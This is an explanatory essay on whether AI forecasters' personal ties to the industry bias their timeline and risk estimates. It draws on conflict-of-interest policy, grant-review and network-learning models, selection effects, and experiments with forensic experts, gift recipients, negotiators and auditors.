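# Social network position as a source of bias in expert AI forecasts

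## What it means for an expert to be close to an industry

Governments, companies and charities ask experts how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and how dangerous it may become. Many of those experts know the people who build it. They studied together, wrote papers together, worked in the same laboratory, or are friends. Disclosure rules deal mainly with money and don't cover most of these ties. Researchers in medicine, finance and science funding have studied whether such ties bias an expert's judgment and whether they also improve it. Hardly anyone has measured the personal ties of AI forecasters directly, so most conclusions about them are based on analogy with those fields.

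An expert can be close to an industry through personal ties without having a financial stake in it. Suppose a computer science professor has never accepted money from an AI company and owns no shares in one, but four of her former doctoral students and the co-author of her best-known paper work at AI laboratories. She also spends a week every summer with a college friend who runs a research team at one of them. Asked in a survey for the year by which AI is as likely as not to match human professionals at most of their work, she answers 2031. An equally well-read colleague with no friends in the industry answers 2042. Both would write "none" on a disclosure form, so the form would not show that their ties to the industry differ.

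Her answer is an AI timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and had run its survey four times by 2024, according to its *FAQ*. A risk scenario is an account of how AI might cause serious harm, often with a probability attached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the users of such forecasts: officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital, and laboratory leaders planning research. It also describes policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how much lead time they thought they had, and the two professors' forecasts differ in lead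 time by eleven years.

Some people who seek AI forecasts use an elicitation protocol, a fixed procedure for collecting probability judgments from experts and combining them. Others ask superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly in geopolitical tournaments, and need not have any link to the AI industry.

### Ties without payments

A social tie is a lasting personal or professional link between two people, such as shared schooling, co-authorship, past employment or friendship. The professor has six ties that lead into the industry. Her network position is her place in the whole web of ties, defined by whom she knows, how closely she knows them, and which cluster she belongs to. Proximity is narrower and covers only how many links separate her from the industry she is judging and how strong those links are. An explicit conflict of interest is a payment,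 shareholding, job or contract that disclosure rules require an expert to declare, and she has none.

The usual definition of a conflict of interest covers her. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on medicine, defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one, such as the integrity of research. It counts favours to friends, students and colleagues as secondary interests. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and compare, and the committee explicitly said that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests.

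The legal scholar Marc Rodwin thinks it is a mistake to count intellectual leanings and other non-financial interests as conflicts of interest. He argues in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the law has long had a clear concept of a conflict of interest, which arises when someone obliged to serve a party or perform a role has incentives or conflicting loyalties that encourage them to breach that obligation. On his account, if non-financial interests count too, every possible source of bias becomes a conflict of interest and the term becomes useless. Rodwin adds that most writers who want the wider definition also want more tolerance for financial conflicts.

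The professor's case partly supports his objection, because when she answers a survey she has no client and has promised loyalty to nobody. A seat on a government advisory panel would change that. But he objects to the label and the regulation that comes with it. Whether friendships affect forecasts is a separate, empirical question that the choice of label doesn't settle.

An expert's closeness to an industry is hard to study because outsiders can rarely look up the expert's ties to people in it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the charitable funder for which one of the most influential models of AI timelines was built, has generally not published its staff's relationships with grantees since August 2017. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* is meant partly to protect the privacy of both. Staff who investigate grants do update an internal list of possible conflicts at least once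 a year, and Open Philanthropy may respond by bringing in an independent reviewer or having the staff member step aside. Researchers who want to compare experts' forecasts with their friendships have to infer the friendships from public evidence such as co-authorship and employment histories.

### Five routes from a tie to a forecast

A tie to the industry could shift the professor's answer if the professor gets information from people there, adopts their assumptions, feels goodwill toward them or wants to return a favor, or hopes for a job or continued access. The tie could also affect whether the professor is included in the pool of experts.

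Shared information is the most innocent of these. The expert's former students see things that she can't. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on how far AI already speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity figures, belongs to the laboratories. They add that outsiders rely largely on self-reports from laboratory researchers, who have incentives to play up AI's contribution. A friend at a laboratory may therefore tell her real news, but may also pass on enthusiasm without the numbers she would need to check it.

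An expert with friends in the industry may adopt their assumptions without noticing. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (The Harvard Crimson, 2025) reports that Schmidt, who led Google until 2011, told a Harvard audience that AI would be able to learn from itself within four years. He calls the outlook behind this prediction the "San Francisco Consensus". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he uses that name because everyone in San Francisco believes it, or "everyone I know, anyway". Agreement among his acquaintances could mean that they reached the same view independently or that they picked it up from one another.

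*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the second possibility. Its author suspects that few people who quote a timeline have worked one out themselves, and that the views in circulation may all come from the same ten or so people, with listeners counting each repetition as new evidence. One reader replied that technical arguments don't solve this, since people may accept an argument mainly because they trust whoever made it. The author is an insider who knows the community well, but none of this is measured.

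If the suspicion is right, experts' errors will be correlated, meaning that several experts make the same mistakes because they draw on the same sources or on one another. Sarma and colleagues raise the same worry about forecasting communities and AI laboratories, which "share social networks and incentives", though they cite no measurement of this. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of experts, which is how many independent experts would give the same precision as the actual panel. This number falls quickly as errors become more alike. But social ties don't determine opinions, and the same report observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

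Goodwill affects a different part of the judgment. If the professor puts a high probability on catastrophe, she is telling four former students that their work endangers people. She may be lenient without being asked and without realizing it. The National Academies cite social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence people's decisions, and can do so without their being aware of it. That research concerns gifts in medicine, so applying it to friendship and forecasts is an inference.

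An expert can also be close to an industry because of what it might give her later. If she hopes for a job there, she has no contract to declare. Similarly, she may depend on the industry for access to data or models. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who depend on a social media company's official data feed may hesitate to publish work based on data they gathered by other means, for fear of losing the feed. They also describe a study of the 2020 US election for which Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with two academic leads who already had ties to it. The leads chose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". An academic who wants access to an unreleased AI model is in a comparable position,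 although the article's evidence is mostly about social media.

The last route is a selection effect, a distortion that arises from who enters a field, is invited to a panel, or answers a survey. It doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for companies funding only scientists whose methods and views already suit them, without interfering in their work. Every scientist remains sincere, but the field's average opinion shifts as the funded ones become editors and reviewers. Something similar could happen with AI forecasts if people who expect little from AI move to other subjects, or if organisers fill a panel with people they already know.

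Homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, makes it harder to tell whether an expert's ties influence her forecast. Perhaps the professor expected rapid progress twenty years ago and attracted students who agreed with her, who then left for the laboratories. Her ties would then be a result of her forecast, and cutting them would not change her prediction of 2031.

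### Better informed, biased, or both

We can't measure the professor's bias by the gap between 2031 and 2042, because the gap doesn't show which of the two people is wrong. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, as opposed to scatter. The professor may have an information advantage, meaning that her forecasts are more accurate because she knows insiders.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin game to separate the two. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should always say 0.25. One who has seen the first toss should say 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head, which still averages 0.25. Now suppose a forecaster wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The last column shows each forecaster's average squared error, where lower is better.

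| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing, unbiased | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Sees nothing, biased | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.200 |
| Sees first toss, unbiased | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Sees first toss, biased | 0 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.130 |

The insider in the bottom row is biased towards heads but still comfortably beats the unbiased outsider in the top row. When the first toss comes up heads, the insider forecasts 0.6 and the outsider 0.25. Information accounts for 0.25 of the 0.35 gap and bias for the other 0.10, but an observer who sees only the two forecasts cannot work out that split.

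In the general model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\* exceeds zero, and the forecaster works from a personal reading of the signals, Z₀. Bias is the difference in averages, E[Z₀] − E[Z\*]. Information is the covariance of Z₀ with Z\*, which measures how closely the reading moves with the truth. Noise is the remaining variance in Z₀. Under these definitions, a friendship can raise both bias and information. The arrival of human-level AI is a single event, and Satopää and colleagues point out that separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is difficult and arguably impossible.

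Two tests can help determine whether an expert's ties to an industry bias their forecasts. The first compares many forecasts with the outcomes of resolved questions, to see whether close experts erred in one direction and whether they were more accurate overall. This test can't identify why their forecasts leaned that way, and it needs questions whose answers don't all depend on one common cause. If AI advances faster than expected for two years, everyone who habitually predicts early dates will look accurate. The second test looks for a change in an expert's ties that leaves their knowledge unchanged. If the forecast then changes, information can't be the explanation. Such cases are rare outside the laboratory because new ties usually bring new information.

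In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2013) used both outcomes and differences in ties to study grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured outcomes by later publications and citations, even for rejected proposals, since applicants often publish the work anyway. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific qualifications, so she compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them.

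Li's reasoning about what to look for also applies well here. If closeness brings only information, a close reviewer helps strong applications and hurts weak ones, whereas if it brings only bias, both shift in the same direction. Li found both patterns. In the 2013 draft, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality, and close reviewers were also better at telling good proposals from poor ones. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

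That result is a reason to hesitate before removing the professor from a panel. It is less useful for deciding how far to trust the date she forecasts, because citing a person's work is a weaker tie than friendship, and NIH reviewers judge proposals in a field where results arrive within a few years. In Li's model, once a reviewer's bias passes a certain level, the committee can learn nothing from the reviewer's advice.

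### Which way closeness pushes

Reviewers in Li's study favoured work near their own, though Li had allowed that they might instead be harsher on it, since a reviewer might see a close applicant as a competitor. The direction of the bias is even less obvious in AI forecasts. Friends at a laboratory who are excited about their next model may lead the professor to forecast earlier dates, but she may forecast later ones if they tell her about failed experiments. Her affection for them may also lower her estimate of the risk.

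An expert whose friends belong to the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work on preventing AI catastrophes, could instead feel pressure to give a high estimate of risk. The danger is a common assumption in that community, and a low estimate may disappoint friends. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* described a related habit, "anti-deference", in which members of the community hear a well-known sceptic deny that current methods can ever produce human-level AI and become more convinced that it is near. The industry and safety communities overlap because laboratories employ safety researchers, so one person may feel pressure from friends in both directions.

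Measuring only how close experts are to the industry can hide the effect of their ties. Suppose ties to laboratory managers lower experts' risk estimates by ten percentage points and ties to safety advocates raise them by ten. A study that pooled both kinds of expert as "close to the industry" could report an average effect of zero, even though these ties had changed every expert's forecast.

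## Models of how shared contacts and self-selection distort a panel's forecast

Someone who worries about one expert's ties can ask more experts and average their answers. This works well when the experts' errors are independent, because one person's early date offsets another's late one. It works much less well when they have all learned from the same people, and it doesn't reduce an error they all make in the same direction. The simple models below show how large these effects can get. Most of their numbers are invented, so they show how a given amount of dependence would affect a forecast but don't measure how much dependence there is among AI experts.

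### Why fifty experts can be worth three

Suppose n experts each forecast a date, and each forecast equals the true date plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance, s². Any two experts' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s², one for each expert, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each expert paired with each of the others. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average forecast:

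s²/n + (n − 1)rs²/n = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, but the first part, rs², stays however many experts join. A panel of m independent experts would have variance s²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifty experts whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.3 are therefore worth 50/15.7, or about 3.2, independent experts. Adding more such experts could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 3.3.

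| Panel size | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such limits and called them "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising because one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

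The formula also explains some older advice about panel size. Whatever the value of r, averaging two experts gives half of the maximum improvement possible from averaging, and averaging three gives two thirds. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviews one study in which most of the gain came from the first two or three forecasters, and another that recommends using between 6 and 20 forecasters, with more when they differ more.

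The value of r for real experts is hard to estimate. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu collect correlations between experts' judgments of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures can't go straight into the formula, which needs the correlation between errors, because accurate judgments can correlate without any shared error. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would agree completely and make no errors. But in the cases Broomell and Budescu calculated, accuracy alone would force a correlation of at most 0.5, so it probably doesn't explain figures as high as these.

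Experts who aren't friends can also make highly correlated judgments. Broomell and Budescu asked 16 fantasy-league enthusiasts to judge the value of unnamed baseball players from statistics. They randomly divided the enthusiasts into four groups and gave the groups different sets of statistics. The correlation between judgments ranged from 0.61 in the group whose statistics overlapped least to 0.88 in the group whose statistics overlapped most. AI experts who read the same papers and benchmark results could similarly make the same mistakes without having met. A low effective number of experts therefore doesn't prove that social ties are responsible.

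### A panel of insiders and a panel of outsiders

So far the errors have averaged zero. If every expert also has the same bias b, the average forecast has it too, and its mean squared error is

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Suppose insiders, who have friends at AI laboratories, forecast human-level AI three years too early on average. Their errors have a standard deviation of 4 years, and the correlation between them is 0.5 because insiders hear the same news from the same people. Outsiders have no bias but know less, so their errors have a standard deviation of 7 years, with a correlation of 0.1. The errors below are in squared years.

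| Panel | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| One outsider | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Ten insiders | 9 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| Ten outsiders | 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Five of each | 2.3 | 5.8 | 8.1 |

One insider has a lower error than one outsider, but ten outsiders have a lower error than ten insiders. Even four outsiders (15.9) would do better than any number of insiders, whose error never falls below 17. The evenly mixed panel does best of the three because it halves the insiders' bias and because the two groups' errors partly cancel. A panel of three insiders and seven outsiders would lower the error further, to 7.3, while seven insiders and three outsiders (10.7) would do worse than ten outsiders.

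Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who showed that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individual available.

The ranking of the panels depends heavily on the numbers I invented. If the insiders' bias were under about eight months, ten insiders would beat ten outsiders. The mixed panel's advantage is even more fragile, because it depends on the assumption that insiders' errors are independent of outsiders' errors. A correlation of 0.09 between the two groups' errors would eliminate its lead over ten outsiders, which is less than the correlation I assumed among the outsiders. The correlation between the groups could easily be higher than 0.09 if the outsiders get their ideas about AI from interviews with laboratory staff.

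The example also assumes that outsiders have no bias. If they forecast three years too late, a panel of five insiders and five outsiders would be even more accurate, because the two biases would cancel. If they forecast three years too early, as the insiders do, mixing the groups would not reduce the bias.

The answers alone would not show which panel is better. On any one question, the insiders' answers would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 years and the outsiders' about 6.6, so the less accurate panel of ten would look more certain. Over a hundred questions, the insiders' shared error would make their forecasts too early on some and too late on others. But the arrival date of human-level AI is a single question, and on it the shared error moves the whole panel in one direction, as a bias would.

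An organiser could in principle estimate b, s and r from past forecasts and weight the experts accordingly. Clemen reports that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly in practice, and that simple averages often did better. A likely reason, given in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, is that estimating skill and correlation from a short record adds its own errors.

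### How conversation gives some people extra weight

The formulas take r as given. A model by the statistician Morris DeGroot shows how conversation can produce it. Each person starts with an opinion and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, usually including their own. If T is the table of weights and p(t) is the list of opinions after round t, then p(t) = T p(t − 1). The group ends up agreeing if everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners and the opinions don't swap back and forth forever.

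Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, calculate the outcome for a four-person network that they also used in the laboratory. Each person gives their own view the same weight as that of each person they listen to. The names and dates here are invented.

| Person | Listens to | First forecast | After one round | After two rounds | Weight in final consensus |
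|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dev | 2030 | 2035.0 | 2035.8 | 38% |
| Ben | Ana, Chloe | 2050 | 2040.0 | 2038.3 | 7% |
| Chloe | Ana, Ben, Dev | 2040 | 2040.0 | 2037.9 | 19% |
| Dev | Ana, Chloe | 2040 | 2036.7 | 2037.2 | 36% |

The average of the four first forecasts is 2040, but the group settles on 2037. Chloe hears from everyone, so after one round she has the correct average. She then treats the others' revised forecasts as new evidence, although they include Ana's original 2030 several times over, and drifts away from 2040. A survey of all four afterwards would record 2037 four times, which would look like strong agreement.

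DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. It makes a person's influence depend on their connections as well as their accuracy. Ana knows no more than Ben, yet her first guess counts more than five times as much. Influence depends on both the number of listeners and who they are. Chloe and Dev each have two listeners, but one of Dev's is Ana, whom everybody hears, so Dev has almost twice Chloe's influence.

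Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when individual errors cancel out in a large crowd. They assume that everyone starts with an independent, unbiased guess, and show that the consensus approaches the truth as the crowd grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. If all attention is mutual and people weight their contacts equally, a person's influence is their number of contacts divided by the total for everyone, so the consensus misses the truth only if someone's share of that total stays substantial as the crowd grows.

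A leader can strongly influence a group's consensus even if each follower gives her opinion little weight, provided she gives theirs little weight too. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, each follower listens only to themselves and to a leader. If each follower gives the leader a weight of a, and the leader gives the followers a combined weight of d, the leader's share of the final consensus is a/(a + d). If both weights are 10 percent, followers keep 90 percent of the weight for their own opinions, but half of the consensus still comes from the leader's first guess, whether there are a hundred followers or a million. If everyone's first guess is independent and equally good, the consensus is then no more accurate than the average of four independent forecasts. If the leader instead gave the followers half of her weight, her share would fall to one sixth, and the limit would rise to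 36 forecasts.

According to Golub and Jackson, a large crowd stays accurate if small groups within it do not receive vastly more attention than they give and do not confine their own attention to a narrow circle. A laboratory could fail both conditions if its staff have many outside readers but mostly read one another. The speed at which a group agrees is not evidence that it is right, since people who all listen to one person will agree at once and share that person's errors.

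There are good reasons not to apply this model too literally to AI experts. Golub and Jackson's warning about small groups of opinion-makers does not apply to people whose information is far better than everyone else's, and some laboratory staff may have such information. People can also learn to discount a source they keep hearing, whereas the weights in the model never change. DeMarzo and colleagues' version also predicts that opinions on many issues will line up along a single left-right dimension. Page (2020) tested this in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias* and found that French political opinions before a presidential election were far from one-dimensional. That counts against the model as a full account of political opinion, though people may still double-count what they hear.

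The assumption of unbiased first guesses matters even more here. If everyone's first guess is three years too early, any weighted average of those guesses will also be three years too early, so changing who listens to whom cannot correct the error.

### A thousand timelines from ten people

Sam Clarke suspects in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that the timelines in circulation come from about ten people. Suppose a thousand people each repeat the timeline of one of ten forecasters, and each forecaster has a hundred followers. The thousand are then as informative as ten independent experts at most. If the ten forecasters' own errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are as informative as 2.7. Yet two people picked at random would share a source only about one time in ten, so someone who compared a few pairs could easily conclude that their views were independent.

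Unlike the people in DeGroot's model, most of the people repeating a timeline in the situation Clarke describes never had one of their own. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to such people. Each informed person's opinion then counts roughly in proportion to how many people are closer to them in the network than to any other informed person, with well-connected people counting for more. The eventual consensus may reflect only a fraction of what the informed people knew, even in networks where the original model would have used all of it.

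Clarke expects people in this position to become overconfident, and the people who talk to one another most to converge on similar timelines without good reason. Clarke adds that this isn't always bad, because it can be useful for different groups to do serious work on different assumptions.

One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. The dozen or so forecasts were therefore roughly one forecast, repeated, but AI did reach the threshold about a year later. This is one person's recollection, and he no longer remembered what the threshold was, but it suggests that copied forecasts can be accurate.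 If the dozen people made a mistake, it would have been growing more confident each time they heard the same forecast.

Clarke proposes that people say whose timeline they are using and how they arrived at their own view, so that listeners could count each source once. This would correct for the repetition, but the ten original forecasters might still be unrepresentative.

### Optimists who choose the field

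AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers are probably unrepresentative. A person's forecast of when AI will reach human level depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as how hopeful they are by temperament. People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. The researchers would then forecast earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random, even if nobody had influenced them and they had no friends in the industry.

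Suppose, for illustration, that everyone is equally well informed and the average forecast is correct, but temperament shifts individual forecasts with a standard deviation of ten years. If the most optimistic tenth enter the field, their average forecast will be about 17.5 years too early, while the average for everyone else will be only about two years too late. The standard deviation of forecasts among those who enter will also be smaller, at about four years. Selection can therefore make a field both more unanimous and less accurate. People choose careers for many other reasons, so the actual effect of temperament should be weaker.

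AI Impacts looked for the effect in the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The median forecast from AGI researchers was around two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI researchers gave dates several decades earlier than people outside the field, although the samples were small and hard to classify. The statements made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others, so the groups most likely to be optimistic supplied most of the forecasts.

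Selection would produce these gaps, but AI Impacts concedes that expertise could too. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know something other researchers don't. Wishful thinking might also contribute. AI Impacts therefore treats the gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias, and thinks most of the bias is in the smaller, self-selected groups, for the reason the invented example illustrates.

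A commenter on Clarke's post pointed to the same difficulty in philosophy. In a survey of philosophers, about 70 percent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 percent of all respondents. This could be because they have studied the arguments more closely or because believers are more likely to take up the subject, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

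The argument gives a reason to think that AI researchers forecast earlier dates than well-informed people in general would. AI Impacts infers that the researchers' dates are probably too early, but this follows only if well-informed people would be about right. If they would tend to expect AI too late, the optimists who enter the field could be closer to the truth.

Another kind of selection affects which forecasts reach the public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but those who expect it later may have no reason to, so someone collecting predictions will find only the early ones. Similarly, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine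 would pass the Turing test by 2029, the MIRI dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. Surveys should be less biased in this way, because they put the same question to people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that the median date in surveys is later than in public statements by less than a decade. But a survey sent only to AI researchers still misses everyone whose doubts about AI led them to choose another career.

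## Experiments on affiliation, gifts and seeing others' answers

If an experimenter assigns ties at random and gives everyone the same evidence, any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the ties, not from homophily or self-selection. The experiments below used courtroom experts, auditors and students, so everything they suggest about AI forecasters is extrapolated from other fields.

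### Experts who think one side hired them

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the files of the same four real cases and score the offenders on two standard risk tests. To recruit experienced practitioners, they offered a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consultation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution.

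Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts the average prosecution expert above about 80 percent of the defence experts if scores follow a bell curve. The other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim an effect only for "some" experts.

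The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two tests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. AI timeline forecasts have no scoring manual, so they may leave even more room for this kind of bias, though nobody in this experiment made a similar forecast.

*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that most studies of partiality among forensic experts use real cases, which reveal the partiality but not its cause. For example, lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way.

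Later experiments on a related task had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two earlier sets of experiments in which mock experts judged a witness's credibility after reading a letter from the defence or the prosecution. The letters shifted judgments in one set but not the other, although both used the same materials. In the paper's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assessed an ambiguous child abuse case for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those working for the victim's lawyer rated the credibility of the allegations at about 27 out of 100 on average, compared with 20 for those working for the defence. The differences between the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

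The side participants worked for had a clearer effect on which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim), the two opposing groups differed by 0.19. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for at least 206 participants but could not find enough qualified people, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Each side's letter also stressed that side's arguments, so the groups differed in what they had read first as well as in whom they worked for.

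### A gift worth a tenth of the fee

Hired experts have a reason to please their clients. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) tested a much weaker connection, a small gift from a stranger. Their 2012 working paper describes the game, which they ran with 356 students in Munich. The published version covers 740 undergraduates, according to the American Economic Association.

In each round, a decision maker earns a fixed 20 tokens for choosing between two products on behalf of a client. Each product is a lottery that pays the client one of two amounts with equal probability. The producer whose product she picks earns 16 tokens, and the other earns nothing. Before she chooses, one producer can give her two tokens, which costs him only one. He decides before he learns how good his product is, so she can't infer its quality from the gift. The players are anonymous and change partners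 every round, and the producers never learn what she chose, so she can't expect a reward for favouring the giver.

| Situation | Potential giver's product chosen, all rounds | Chosen when it was the better product |
|---|---|---|
| No gifts possible | 34.2% | 91.7% |
| Gift given | 67.9% | 92.8% |
| Gift withheld | 21.2% | 55.6% |

The gift doubled how often decision makers chose the giver's product. Even when that product was plainly worse, almost half of those who had received a gift chose it, compared with fewer than one in ten when gifts were impossible. Without gifts, decision makers' choices matched what clients wanted 92 percent of the time, so they could tell which product was better. When they bought for themselves instead of a client, the gift had a much weaker effect, and none if the giver's product was much worse. AI forecasters also usually advise someone else, who will suffer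 most of the harm if the forecast is wrong.

When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift, the giver's share of choices fell from 68 to 50 percent, perhaps because the gift cost the producer so little that recipients had come to expect it. Telling clients about the gift and the choice also made little difference. Letting clients share their profits with the decision maker weakened the gift's effect, but clients shared them only 30 percent of the time. When a client could have shared profits and didn't, almost 70 percent of decision makers chose the giver's product even if it was much worse.

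The bottom row of the table may matter for AI companies that give outside experts early access to their models. If experts come to expect access, those left out might judge the company more harshly than if nobody had received it. An experiment with two tokens is only weak evidence for this, but it is another reason not to assume that ties always make experts more favourable to the industry.

### Taking a side and believing it

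The gift recipients knew which product was better and sometimes chose the other one anyway. Their choices are evidence about favours and don't show that gifts change beliefs. Experiments that assign people a role come closer to showing a change in belief, because participants give private estimates and are paid for accuracy.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of these experiments and concludes that people evaluate information selectively in favour of their own side. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each privately predicted how much a real judge, given the same material, had awarded. The judge had awarded $30,560, and in one version anyone who predicted within $5,000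 of that earned a $1 bonus, according to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes (Autor, 2006). On average, the motorcyclists predicted almost twice as much as the drivers.

That version also varied when participants learned their role. Pairs who learned it before reading the file settled less often than pairs who learned it afterwards. Autor's notes suggest that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate. If the same holds for AI forecasts, making friends at a laboratory might affect experts less when they have already studied the evidence.

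Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who learned their role first, but the effect was substantially smaller. When they combined the old and new data in a Bayesian analysis, most of the credibility shifted to the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success because the effect was in the same direction, and they suggest it was smaller because they controlled the setting more tightly. The size of the original effect is probably not a safe guide to other settings.

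Auditors have a professional duty to resist this kind of pressure. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved 29 percent of the company's accounts and the second 21 percent. This difference appeared even though the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

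In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, or agents advising them. Each agent also gave the experimenters a valuation that the buyer and seller never saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

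So paying for accuracy didn't remove the shift. But $3 is a small incentive, and Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman offered it to every agent, so we can't tell whether it reduced the shift. The agents' other pay arrangements made no detectable difference either. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with future business. The last arrangement resembles the position of an academic who hopes for a job at an AI laboratory. But with 56 agents spread over six groups, the experiment could have detected only large differences between pay schemes.

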